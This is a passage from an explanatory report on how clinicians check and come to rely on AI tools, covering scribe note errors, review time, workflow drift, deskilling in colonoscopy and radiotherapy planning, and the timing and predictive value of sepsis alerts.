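The simulation apparently had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show how many of these errors the drafts caused. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without a draft. The drafts are more likely to have caused the drug name error, because a doctor writing from scratch would have had to make the same typing error.

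In everyday use, clinicians often ignore the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all of those they used needed editing. In a Dutch pilot, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 messages, about a quarter. Clinicians are unlikely to pass on errors from drafts they discard, so the risk is greater when a draft seems good enough to keep.

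### Errors in scribe notes

Doctors are less likely to discard an ambient scribe's draft, since they use the scribe to avoid writing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts for four types of error and rated each error from 0 to 5 for its potential to cause harm if left uncorrected.

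| Error type | Drafts affected | Drafts rated 4 or 5 for this error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination, or invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Inclusion of real but wrong or misattributed content | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often dangerous. The most serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change in medication. Physicians rated at least one error 4 or 5 in 19 drafts (5.3%). If the sample was representative, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained such an error.

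Even that may be too low, because the physicians assessed the drafts from memory, usually on the day of the visit, with a median delay of about four hours. If a patient mentioned chest pain and both the scribe and the doctor missed it, the doctor would not report an omission. But some of the reported omissions may reflect only a physician's preference for a fuller note. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer drafts than Taylor and colleagues had requested.

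These are errors in drafts, before the physicians corrected them. The number that remained in the final notes depends on the physicians' review, which is much harder to measure.

### Why edits are a poor measure of checking

The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Some of those 143 notes may well have gone unread, but the editing data cannot identify them, because a physician could also have read an error-free draft in full and rightly signed it unchanged. Physicians had found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so careful readers who corrected only errors would have left far more than 14.9% of the notes unedited.

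Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 drafts they assessed. Yet in the 21 of their notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for the family doctors. The pilot included only three of these specialists, but the pattern suggests that they were rewriting for style or completeness.

A much larger dataset shows similar differences between individuals. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine. They used an algorithm to group 207 clinicians by how they changed the drafts' vocabulary. It classed 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy editors. The other four made no measured change in any section of any note.

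Those four may have signed everything unread, but Cho and colleagues counted medical and everyday terms, such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", and did not check whether the notes were accurate. A clinician who corrected a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg could therefore appear to have changed nothing, while one who replaced "sugar" with "glucose" throughout would look like an active editor. The researchers also told the algorithm to form three groups, so the result is not evidence that clinicians naturally fall into three types.

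A better test is whether editing improves the notes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 60 text consultations with g-AMIE, an experimental Google system. g-AMIE took each patient's history, then drafted a note with a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. Experienced primary care physicians reviewed and edited the drafts, and other physicians rated the versions before and after editing.

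The reviewers' edits produced no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. In 93.3% of the scenarios they did not improve the quality of the diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. The reviewers did, however, consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented, and many of their other edits shortened its long notes.

Good drafts leave little room for improvement, and g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the scenarios. The reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good note contains. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some reviewers wrote with billing in mind, and that rating methods designed for human notes may not suit AI drafts. Their result shows that a physician can put considerable work into a draft without making it measurably better, but it doesn't show that review is useless.

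### How long a proper check takes

Review can remove many errors when people take the time to do it. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

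Those minutes add up quickly in general practice. Among the 141 British GPs who used scribes in *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, the largest group, 45%, saw 26 to 30 patients a day. For a GP who sees 28, reviewing every draft at that pace would take:

28 × 4.5 minutes = 126 minutes, or just over two hours a day

A scribe saves the time the doctor would have spent writing, minus the time spent reviewing. Suppose this GP used to spend five minutes writing each note, or 140 minutes a day. With a 4.5-minute review, the scribe saves only 14 minutes a day. If the GP skims each draft for one minute instead, it saves 112 minutes, 98 of which come from checking less.

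The result is sensitive to both assumptions. GPs reviewing notes on their own patients may be faster than participants in a simulation, and newer software may need fewer corrections. If a proper check takes two minutes, the scribe saves 84 minutes a day without any loss of care. In the survey, 30% of users said the scribe had greatly reduced their documentation time, and 50% said it had slightly reduced it. These figures are the GPs' own impressions and don't measure how carefully anyone checked. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

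A busy doctor might skim drafts because most contain no serious error. If the Californian rate of serious errors applied to this GP, about one or two of the day's 28 drafts would contain one. At 4.5 minutes per draft, the GP would spend around 85 minutes checking for each serious error, and most drafts would need only minor changes or none. Skimming saves time every day, but the harm from a missed error may not appear until much later, perhaps when another doctor acts on the note.

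In the survey, 38% of users reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, 35% when the patient had a complex medical history, and 13% when the patient had cognitive impairment. An appointment with a frail older person and a daughter who helps answer questions may involve all three. Such a patient may also be less able to spot a mistake in the record, so doctors should probably check these notes most carefully, though these appointments tend to leave the least time for it.

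Drafted messages raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 patient conversations. The AI drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. One draft suggested that a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea might need to adjust her diet because of her acid reflux medicine. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said colleagues reported saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but he thought a doctor who had to change three-quarters of a draft might be quicker starting again.

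Reviewing a whole consultation takes longer still. The physicians who oversaw g-AMIE needed about 60% of the time that doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. That saves time, but a hospital that planned for only a quick glance and a signature would give its reviewers far too little time.

### Hurried and tired staff

Staff do not always rely on AI more when they are hurried or tired. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells against a countdown relied on it slightly more, but doctors in a 2026 emergency department trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, used the AI less as their shifts went on.

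*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had SHAKED, a system that combined several LLMs to support clinical decisions. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that decline were steady, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 22% five hours later.

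Poor output does not seem to explain this. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But the system brought little visible benefit. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and an apparent reduction of 9.4 minutes in the consultation cycle could have been due to chance (p = 0.077). Doctors were more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they expected it to help.

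Yesil plausibly blames fatigue, but hours on shift are only a proxy for it. Late in a shift, doctors may also face longer queues or have more patients whose care they have already planned. Fatigue within shifts is an even weaker explanation for why use fell from 68% to 30% over the trial. Doctors were presumably no more tired in the fourth week than in the first, so they may have used the system less because the novelty faded or because they decided it was not worth the time.

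The emergency department and pathology results are compatible if people under pressure drop whatever takes extra effort. Emergency doctors had to open SHAKED, so it was easier not to use it. The pathologists already had the AI's estimate on the screen, and counting the cells themselves took more effort. Scribe notes and marks on mammograms resemble the pathology case, because the output is already there and checking it is extra work. On this account, a tired doctor will use an optional adviser less but sign a drafted note more readily. Neither experiment tested this directly. To do so, researchers would have to plant errors in drafts and compare how many the same doctors catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

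## How checking fades and skill weakens with routine use

A tired doctor who skims a draft on Friday may read every line on Monday, but workflow drift lasts longer because the shortcut becomes the way everyone works and new staff learn it as part of the job. Researchers described this process in spaceflight, the military and industry long before hospitals had today's AI tools, and they disagreed about what causes it.

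### Three accounts of drift

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. All seven crew members died. Engineers had seen damage to these seals after earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they tried repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, and that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

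The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. When a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then became evidence at the next review. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", although people often use her phrase for rule-breaking. NASA staff had gradually changed what they counted as acceptable and then kept to the new standard.

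Suppose a hospital introduces an ambient scribe on condition that doctors read every draft in full before signing. Doctors soon report that it sometimes lists a stopped drug as current. A safety committee reviews the cases, finds no harm, reminds staff to check the drug list and lets them keep using the scribe. When the scribe later attributes a relative's remark to the patient, the committee compares the error with those it has already accepted, not with the original standard. After a year of decisions that each looked reasonable, the hospital tolerates an error rate that would have ended the pilot.

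Scott Snook, a US Army officer, put less weight on official decisions. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Written procedure required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopter crews routinely went in earlier, and the fighter pilots did not expect to find them there. Snook used the term "practical drift" for the way local practice gradually moves away from written procedure. Rules written for the worst case seem excessive on ordinary days, so each group develops a routine that suits its own work. These routines cause little trouble until the groups suddenly depend on one another while each assumes that the others still follow the rules.

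In the hospital with the scribe, a doctor might stop reading the drug list because a pharmacist checks it at discharge, and the pharmacist might trust the list because a doctor has signed it. Either shortcut is fairly safe as long as the other person still checks. If both stop checking, a wrong drug can stay on the list from the consultation until the patient goes home.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought that drift could occur even when no committee had approved it and no teams had misunderstood each other. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured work as moving within three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure, and staff push it away from overload. Both pressures drive it towards the safety limit, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it. Rasmussen also argued that layered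 safeguards can hide this drift, since a breach of one has no visible effect while the others hold.

The busy GP in the earlier example needed about two hours a day to review scribe drafts at 4.5 minutes each. If the practice fills the time saved on typing with more appointments, or sets a productivity target, review is the easiest part of the day to shorten. Review time might fall to three minutes per draft and later to one, without anyone deciding that one minute is enough.

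An investigator would look for different evidence under each account. If Vaughan's explanation is right, records should show that people considered known errors and accepted them. To test Snook's, the investigator would ask each team what it believes the others check. If Rasmussen's is right, checking time should fall as workload rises, even among staff who know the rule and agree with it. Retraining staff in the procedure would do little if this is the cause.

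Nurses were working around a computerised safety check well before hospitals adopted current AI tools. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and colleagues studied five hospitals where nurses were supposed to scan each patient's wristband and drugs so that a computer could confirm the match. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff and analysed logs, and identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorjambs or their belt rings. Others carried several patients' pre-scanned drugs on one cart. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

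Koppel and colleagues also found 31 types of cause for the workarounds, including smudged labels, failing batteries, poor wireless connections and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Many of these nurses were probably trying to give drugs on time with faulty equipment, which fits Rasmussen's account better than carelessness does. But the computer records the same scan whether the barcode is on a wrist or a doorjamb, so a manager reading the log would see a completed safety check. The researchers catalogued the workarounds but did not track their spread, so we cannot tell from their study how quickly such habits form.

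### Why skipping a check seems safe

Experience ought to correct a bad habit, but it teaches the wrong lesson when harm is rare. Suppose 5% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and 2% of the errors that staff let through cause visible harm. The chance that one skipped check leads to visible harm is:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

A doctor who skips 500 checks lets through 25 errors on average. The chance of seeing no harm at all is:

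0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, or 61%

If each check takes two minutes, this doctor has also saved nearly 17 hours. Any harm may appear in another department, with nothing to connect it to the skipped check.

A colleague who carefully makes the same 500 checks finds about 25 errors, or one in every 20 outputs, and so regularly sees evidence that checking is worthwhile. The doctor who skips the checks loses that evidence, so the two could honestly disagree about how reliable the tool is, even while working side by side.

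The hospital is better placed than any one doctor to notice the harm from skipped checks. If 20 doctors each skip 500 checks, together they let through about 500 errors, and about ten of these cause visible harm. The chance that none of the doctors sees any harm is about one in 22,000. But most of them will have seen no harm, so the hospital will find the pattern only if somebody collects the cases and traces each one to the tool.

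A more accurate tool harms fewer patients but makes it harder for staff to learn from experience that skipping checks is risky. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, 500 skipped checks let through five errors, and the chance of seeing no harm rises to 90%. Skipping some of these checks may be sensible if the time goes to patients who need it more. It becomes dangerous if the tool gets worse and staff have lost the habit of checking that would have shown them the change.

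### How workflow drift can hide model drift

Model drift is a change in the tool's accuracy, so unlike workflow drift, it can happen even when staff follow the approved procedure exactly. It may occur, for example, when a hospital begins to admit older patients or its laboratory adopts a new test. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a model can keep giving the same answer to the same input while its accuracy declines because the pattern of disease has changed. A clinician treating individual patients may notice one absurd output, but a gradual decline across thousands of patients is much harder to see.

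A rise in overrides may be a sign that a model is making more errors, but only if staff continue to check its outputs as carefully as before. In the invented example below, the model's error rate doubles over a year while staff become half as likely to catch each error. In this simplified example, staff override only wrong outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | At approval | One year later |
|---|---|---|
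| Wrong outputs | 50 | 100 |
| Share of errors staff catch | 80% | 40% |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 60 |

Staff still make 40 overrides, but six times as many errors get through. If staff had kept catching 80% of errors, overrides would have doubled to 80 and somebody might have investigated.

Staff who accept a tool's suggestions too readily can also distort the data a hospital uses to judge the tool's accuracy. If the hospital compares the tool's diagnoses with those doctors enter in the record, a doctor who accepts every suggestion makes the tool look perfect. A fall in overrides may therefore mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking it. To find out which, someone has to judge a sample of cases without seeing the tool's answers.

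### What researchers have measured over time

Much of the research on reliance covers a single session, which is too short to show the habits that Vaughan, Snook and Rasmussen described. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, also used a single session but measured trust repeatedly within it. They asked 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, recruited through a paid online panel, to judge 21 short fictional cases. Each case came with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was correct.

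Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones, or 13% excluding cases in which they ran out of time. Trust fell by an average of 0.027 points per case, or about half a point from the first case to the last. However, it fell by about 1.1 points in one of the two sets of cases and hardly changed in the other.

The first four recommendations were correct in both sets, and the fifth was wrong. In the set where trust later declined, participants' trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth, before they learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong. Many had evidently noticed something suspicious, yet 16 of the 34 accepted the recommendation. A decline in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that people will reject bad advice.

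These results are weak evidence on whether checking fades at work. Participants received immediate feedback on every decision, and the AI was wrong more than half the time, both of which should keep people alert. Users of a hospital tool that is right 95 times in 100, and whose errors are seldom discovered, would have much less to keep them alert.

Reliance can also decline over weeks, as it did in the emergency department trial described by Yesil. But that trial measured how often doctors opened an optional adviser, not how carefully they checked its answers. Measuring workflow drift directly would require following the same clinicians for months and recording how often they override correct and incorrect outputs and how long they spend on each output. Such evidence is scarce, and neither of these studies provides it.

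In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) came closer by following the first 12 months of an AI tool for planning cancer radiotherapy. They knew of no earlier study that had followed radiation oncologists' use of AI at work for a full year. The tool, given the pseudonym RadPlan, proposes a dose plan that should control the tumour while sparing healthy tissue. The 42 participants worked at a North American hospital system with five sites, and included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up treatment plans. The researchers conducted 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

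Planning became 15% faster with the AI. One dosimetrist, who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. This is workflow drift, but the researchers saw no resulting errors, and plan quality remained acceptable.

Most of the evidence of harm comes from what staff said about themselves. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. The researchers give no timings, so the exercise supports the dosimetrists' impressions but doesn't measure how much skill they lost.

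Some of the reduced checking may have been justified. Even sceptical staff thought it rational to trust the tool on routine cases, and many checked unusual ones more closely, as calibrated reliance requires. One senior oncologist, for example, ignored its plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. But less experienced staff sometimes trusted the tool on complex cases too. During the year, the researchers also added a display showing who had changed earlier plans and why, partly to reduce over-reliance, so their study does not show what would have happened without intervention.

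The same paper contains invented material that a reader could mistake for further observations. In one passage, a Dr Perez admits to "clicking through plans like email", a junior dosimetrist, Ben, approves the AI's first suggestion, and red dots mark suspiciously quick approvals. Seven new participants made up this scenario in a workshop to try out the researchers' proposed safeguards. They also imagined the benefits at the end of the story. The paper's comic strip about rusting intuition combines drawings by different participants, although its speech bubbles are their own words. The scenario may help a hospital think about risks, but it is not evidence that these events occurred or that the safeguards work.

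### Whether unaided skill declines

The dosimetrists' impression that they had become slower is hard to verify, because nobody routinely times a plan made without the tool. Changes in skill are easier to measure in colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a laboratory confirms what the doctor removes. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, and researchers can compare doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI, before and after they start using it.

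*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before the centres introduced AI with those in the three months after. In the second period, the AI was on some days and off on others, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

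Before the doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

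Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly work with AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping them find polyps. If this habit persists when the AI is off, doctors may still wait for it to mark polyps.

A heavier workload could explain the fall instead. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The number rose largely because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that hurry or fatigue may have lowered detection. He questioned whether doctors with an average of more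 than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test the workload explanation.

The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The later group included more men, though, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so the groups may have differed in ways they could not adjust for.

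In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which is also below the 28.4% rate without AI in the first period. This raises further doubt about whether doctors lost skill, because busier clinics or healthier patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. But the figures also fit a real loss of skill that the AI only partly offset.

Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be closer to average the next time. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. A general loss of skill should have affected more of the doctors to a similar degree, but the numbers for individual doctors were too small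 to test this properly.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the result but prefer to call it skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots growths, they argue, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. That might be a good exchange while the AI is on. It offers little comfort to a patient who comes on a day when the AI is off. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

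### Later results from Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

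| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, three of the experienced doctors did worse than at the start and three did better.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this result and the Polish one may both hold if any loss of skill is temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. A simpler explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI much, and so were unlikely to lose skill by using it. The AI did not raise their detection rate even while it was on, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

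The Japanese study fits a temporary loss less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of one centre's endoscopy rooms and tracked detection from 2021 to 2023. Doctors therefore still performed some colonoscopies without AI, much as in Poland. Over the three years, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved in their unaided colonoscopies, while those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies.

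Neither study rules out deskilling. Doctors may improve with practice over two or three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The Norwegian measure also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. But both studies lasted much longer than the Polish one and included more colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* relies on the Polish study as its direct evidence of skill loss and treats it only as a signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, which also considers a prospective trial that found neither gain nor loss, calls the findings inconsistent. The Polish study's fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a good reason to run a proper trial, but not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on experienced doctors.

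A loss of skill could also distort trials of the AI tools. In many trials, researchers compare colonoscopies with and without AI, performed by doctors who do both. If regular use of AI lowers these doctors' unaided detection, they find less without AI than they would have before the tool arrived, and the AI appears more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for earlier colonoscopy trials, but the loss of skill is itself uncertain.

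### Trainees who never learn the skill

An experienced doctor whose skills have faded can draw on years of earlier practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have developed those skills. Vaishya and Vaish describe a resident who has to plan treatment for a complex fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the resident would read the images, examine the patient and propose a plan, which a senior surgeon would then challenge. If an AI system immediately classifies the fracture and recommends how to fix it, the resident may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them.

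The resident's checks may then be weaker than they look. Someone who has never planned such an operation can confirm that a recommendation matches the scan and has no obvious contradictions. But to notice that another approach would suit the patient better, they must be able to come up with it themselves, and the AI has been doing that part for them. Vaishya and Vaish support this concern mainly with theories of how people learn, and they accept that AI can also help trainees by giving feedback and pointing out oversights.

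There is some evidence that training with AI helps doctors perform colonoscopies without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training by each of six Polish doctors, three of whom had trained with AI. Those three found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in 12.5% compared with 7.1%. They also appeared to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though inspection times were missing for 38% of the colonoscopies.

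The result is less certain than the study's 6,000 patients make it look, because only three doctors received each kind of training. Detection rates vary widely between doctors, so one unusually careful trainee could account for much of the gap. Still, the three trained with AI found more flat lesions than the other three, which goes against a worry that Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised in a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues. They feared that trainees would learn to look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps, and would miss flat lesions, which AI is worse at finding.

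AI may look better in this study of training than in the fracture example because it gives a different kind of help. When the AI draws a box around a polyp, the trainee can look at the spot and learn what was there, but still has to steer the camera and decide what to do. A complete treatment plan shows the trainee an answer before they have tried to find one. If this explanation is right, colonoscopy results may be a poor guide to how trainees learn diagnosis or treatment planning with an LLM.

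The Norwegian results suggest that doctors may not learn much from the AI's marks, even when the marks are useful. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but after its removal their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start.

### How lost practice increases reliance

When people check an AI's work less often, their skill can weaken, which can lead them to check even less. Suppose a dosimetrist in good practice needs 40 minutes to draw up a plan by hand and compare it with the AI's. After a year of mostly accepting the AI's plans, the dosimetrist needs an hour for the same work and probably does it less accurately. That gives the dosimetrist more reason to skip the check, and each skipped check removes another chance to practise. Something similar may happen where nurses replace room checks with sensors and so see less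 of how residents normally spend the night.

Lost confidence can also make checking less effective. "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree," a physicist told Ehsan and colleagues. The physicist was still checking but could no longer reliably stop an error. In the experiment with 21 cases, Choudhury and colleagues found that more self-confident participants distinguished more sharply between correct and incorrect recommendations when rating their trust. This result was exploratory, and confidence without skill would presumably not help, but it fits the earlier finding that self-confident users are less likely to follow wrong advice.

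No study described here has measured this whole cycle in the same people, and it is not inevitable. Some of the radiotherapy staff made a plan without AI every week to keep in practice, and the Norwegian and Japanese doctors still performed well without AI. The cycle seems most likely where the tool is usually right, people rarely do the task without it, and nobody measures how well they would do on their own.

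Skill can weaken for a long time before anybody notices, because the tool makes up for the loss until it fails or goes offline. One dosimetrist said that without RadPlan she would struggle to keep up with the caseload. If the hospital has used the faster planning to take on more patients, an outage would leave staff who have become slower with more plans to make by hand than before the tool arrived.

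## Alerts that come too late, too often or not at all

When staff check less often, they depend more on software to tell them when something is wrong. But a risk alert can be right about the patient and still be useless if the doctor has already started treatment or nobody reads the message in time.

### From measurement to treatment

An alert involves six steps. Somebody enters data, the software computes a score, the score crosses a threshold, the software sends a message, a person notices it, and somebody acts.

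Suppose a nurse measures a patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure at 14:00 and types them in at 14:25. At 14:30 the software recalculates the score, which crosses the threshold. The nurse is busy with another patient and reads the message at 15:10. A doctor arrives at 15:40 and orders antibiotics, and the patient gets the first dose at 16:30. Treatment begins two and a half hours after the measurement, and the software accounts for five minutes of the delay.

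The Epic Sepsis Model is part of Epic Systems' hospital record software and recalculates its score every 15 or 20 minutes, though missing data can delay this. Its second version does not score patients reliably in their first hour unless they have a complete blood count. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at four US health systems because the patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count.

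An alert can also fail to reach staff in time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two emergency departments in Houston where the alert appeared only when a staff member opened the patient's chart. A high score could therefore go unseen if nobody was thinking about that patient. With bedroom sensors in care homes, there can be a similar delay between the alarm and the visit.

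### Three tests of timing

The same alert can count as timely or late, depending on whether researchers compare its timing with the onset of the condition, the moment a clinician recognised it, or the last moment when action would help.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The software sends an alert at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. The alert came 20 minutes after the doctor had recognised the problem, although it looks useful because it came 40 minutes before onset.

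The comparison with the last useful moment has to allow for the time staff need to respond:

time to spare = last useful moment − time of alert − response time

If treatment must start by 13:00 and staff need two and a half hours to respond, the 10:20 alert leaves ten minutes to spare. An alert at 10:40 would be too late, even though it would still come before the formal onset. Sepsis has no such sharp deadline. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so the value of an alert falls gradually.

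Alerts can also come too early. *A framework to characterize the performance of early warning index alarm systems* therefore sets both a minimum and a maximum warning time. A nurse warned two days ahead may have nothing to do except check the patient again later, and by then may be busy with other patients.

Common measures of accuracy can miss these problems. *Early Warning Systems* (2019) points out that if a tool's alerts are right half the time, the correct ones could come well before anyone could otherwise have recognised sepsis, or well after.

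### What a positive predictive value of 12% means

The best-known test of the Epic model covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% (the share of patients without sepsis for whom it gave no alert) and a positive predictive value of 12%. These figures imply that about 6.6% of stays involved sepsis.

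| Per 1,000 stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 22 ÷ 181, or 12%, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The value is low partly because sepsis is uncommon. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would give 66 true alerts and 136 false ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value of 33%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a positive predictive value measured elsewhere will hold on its own wards.

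The absence of an alert was only weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Among patients without an alert, 95% did not have sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients. A nurse reassured by the lack of an alert would have been relying on a fall in risk from 6.6% to about 5.4%.

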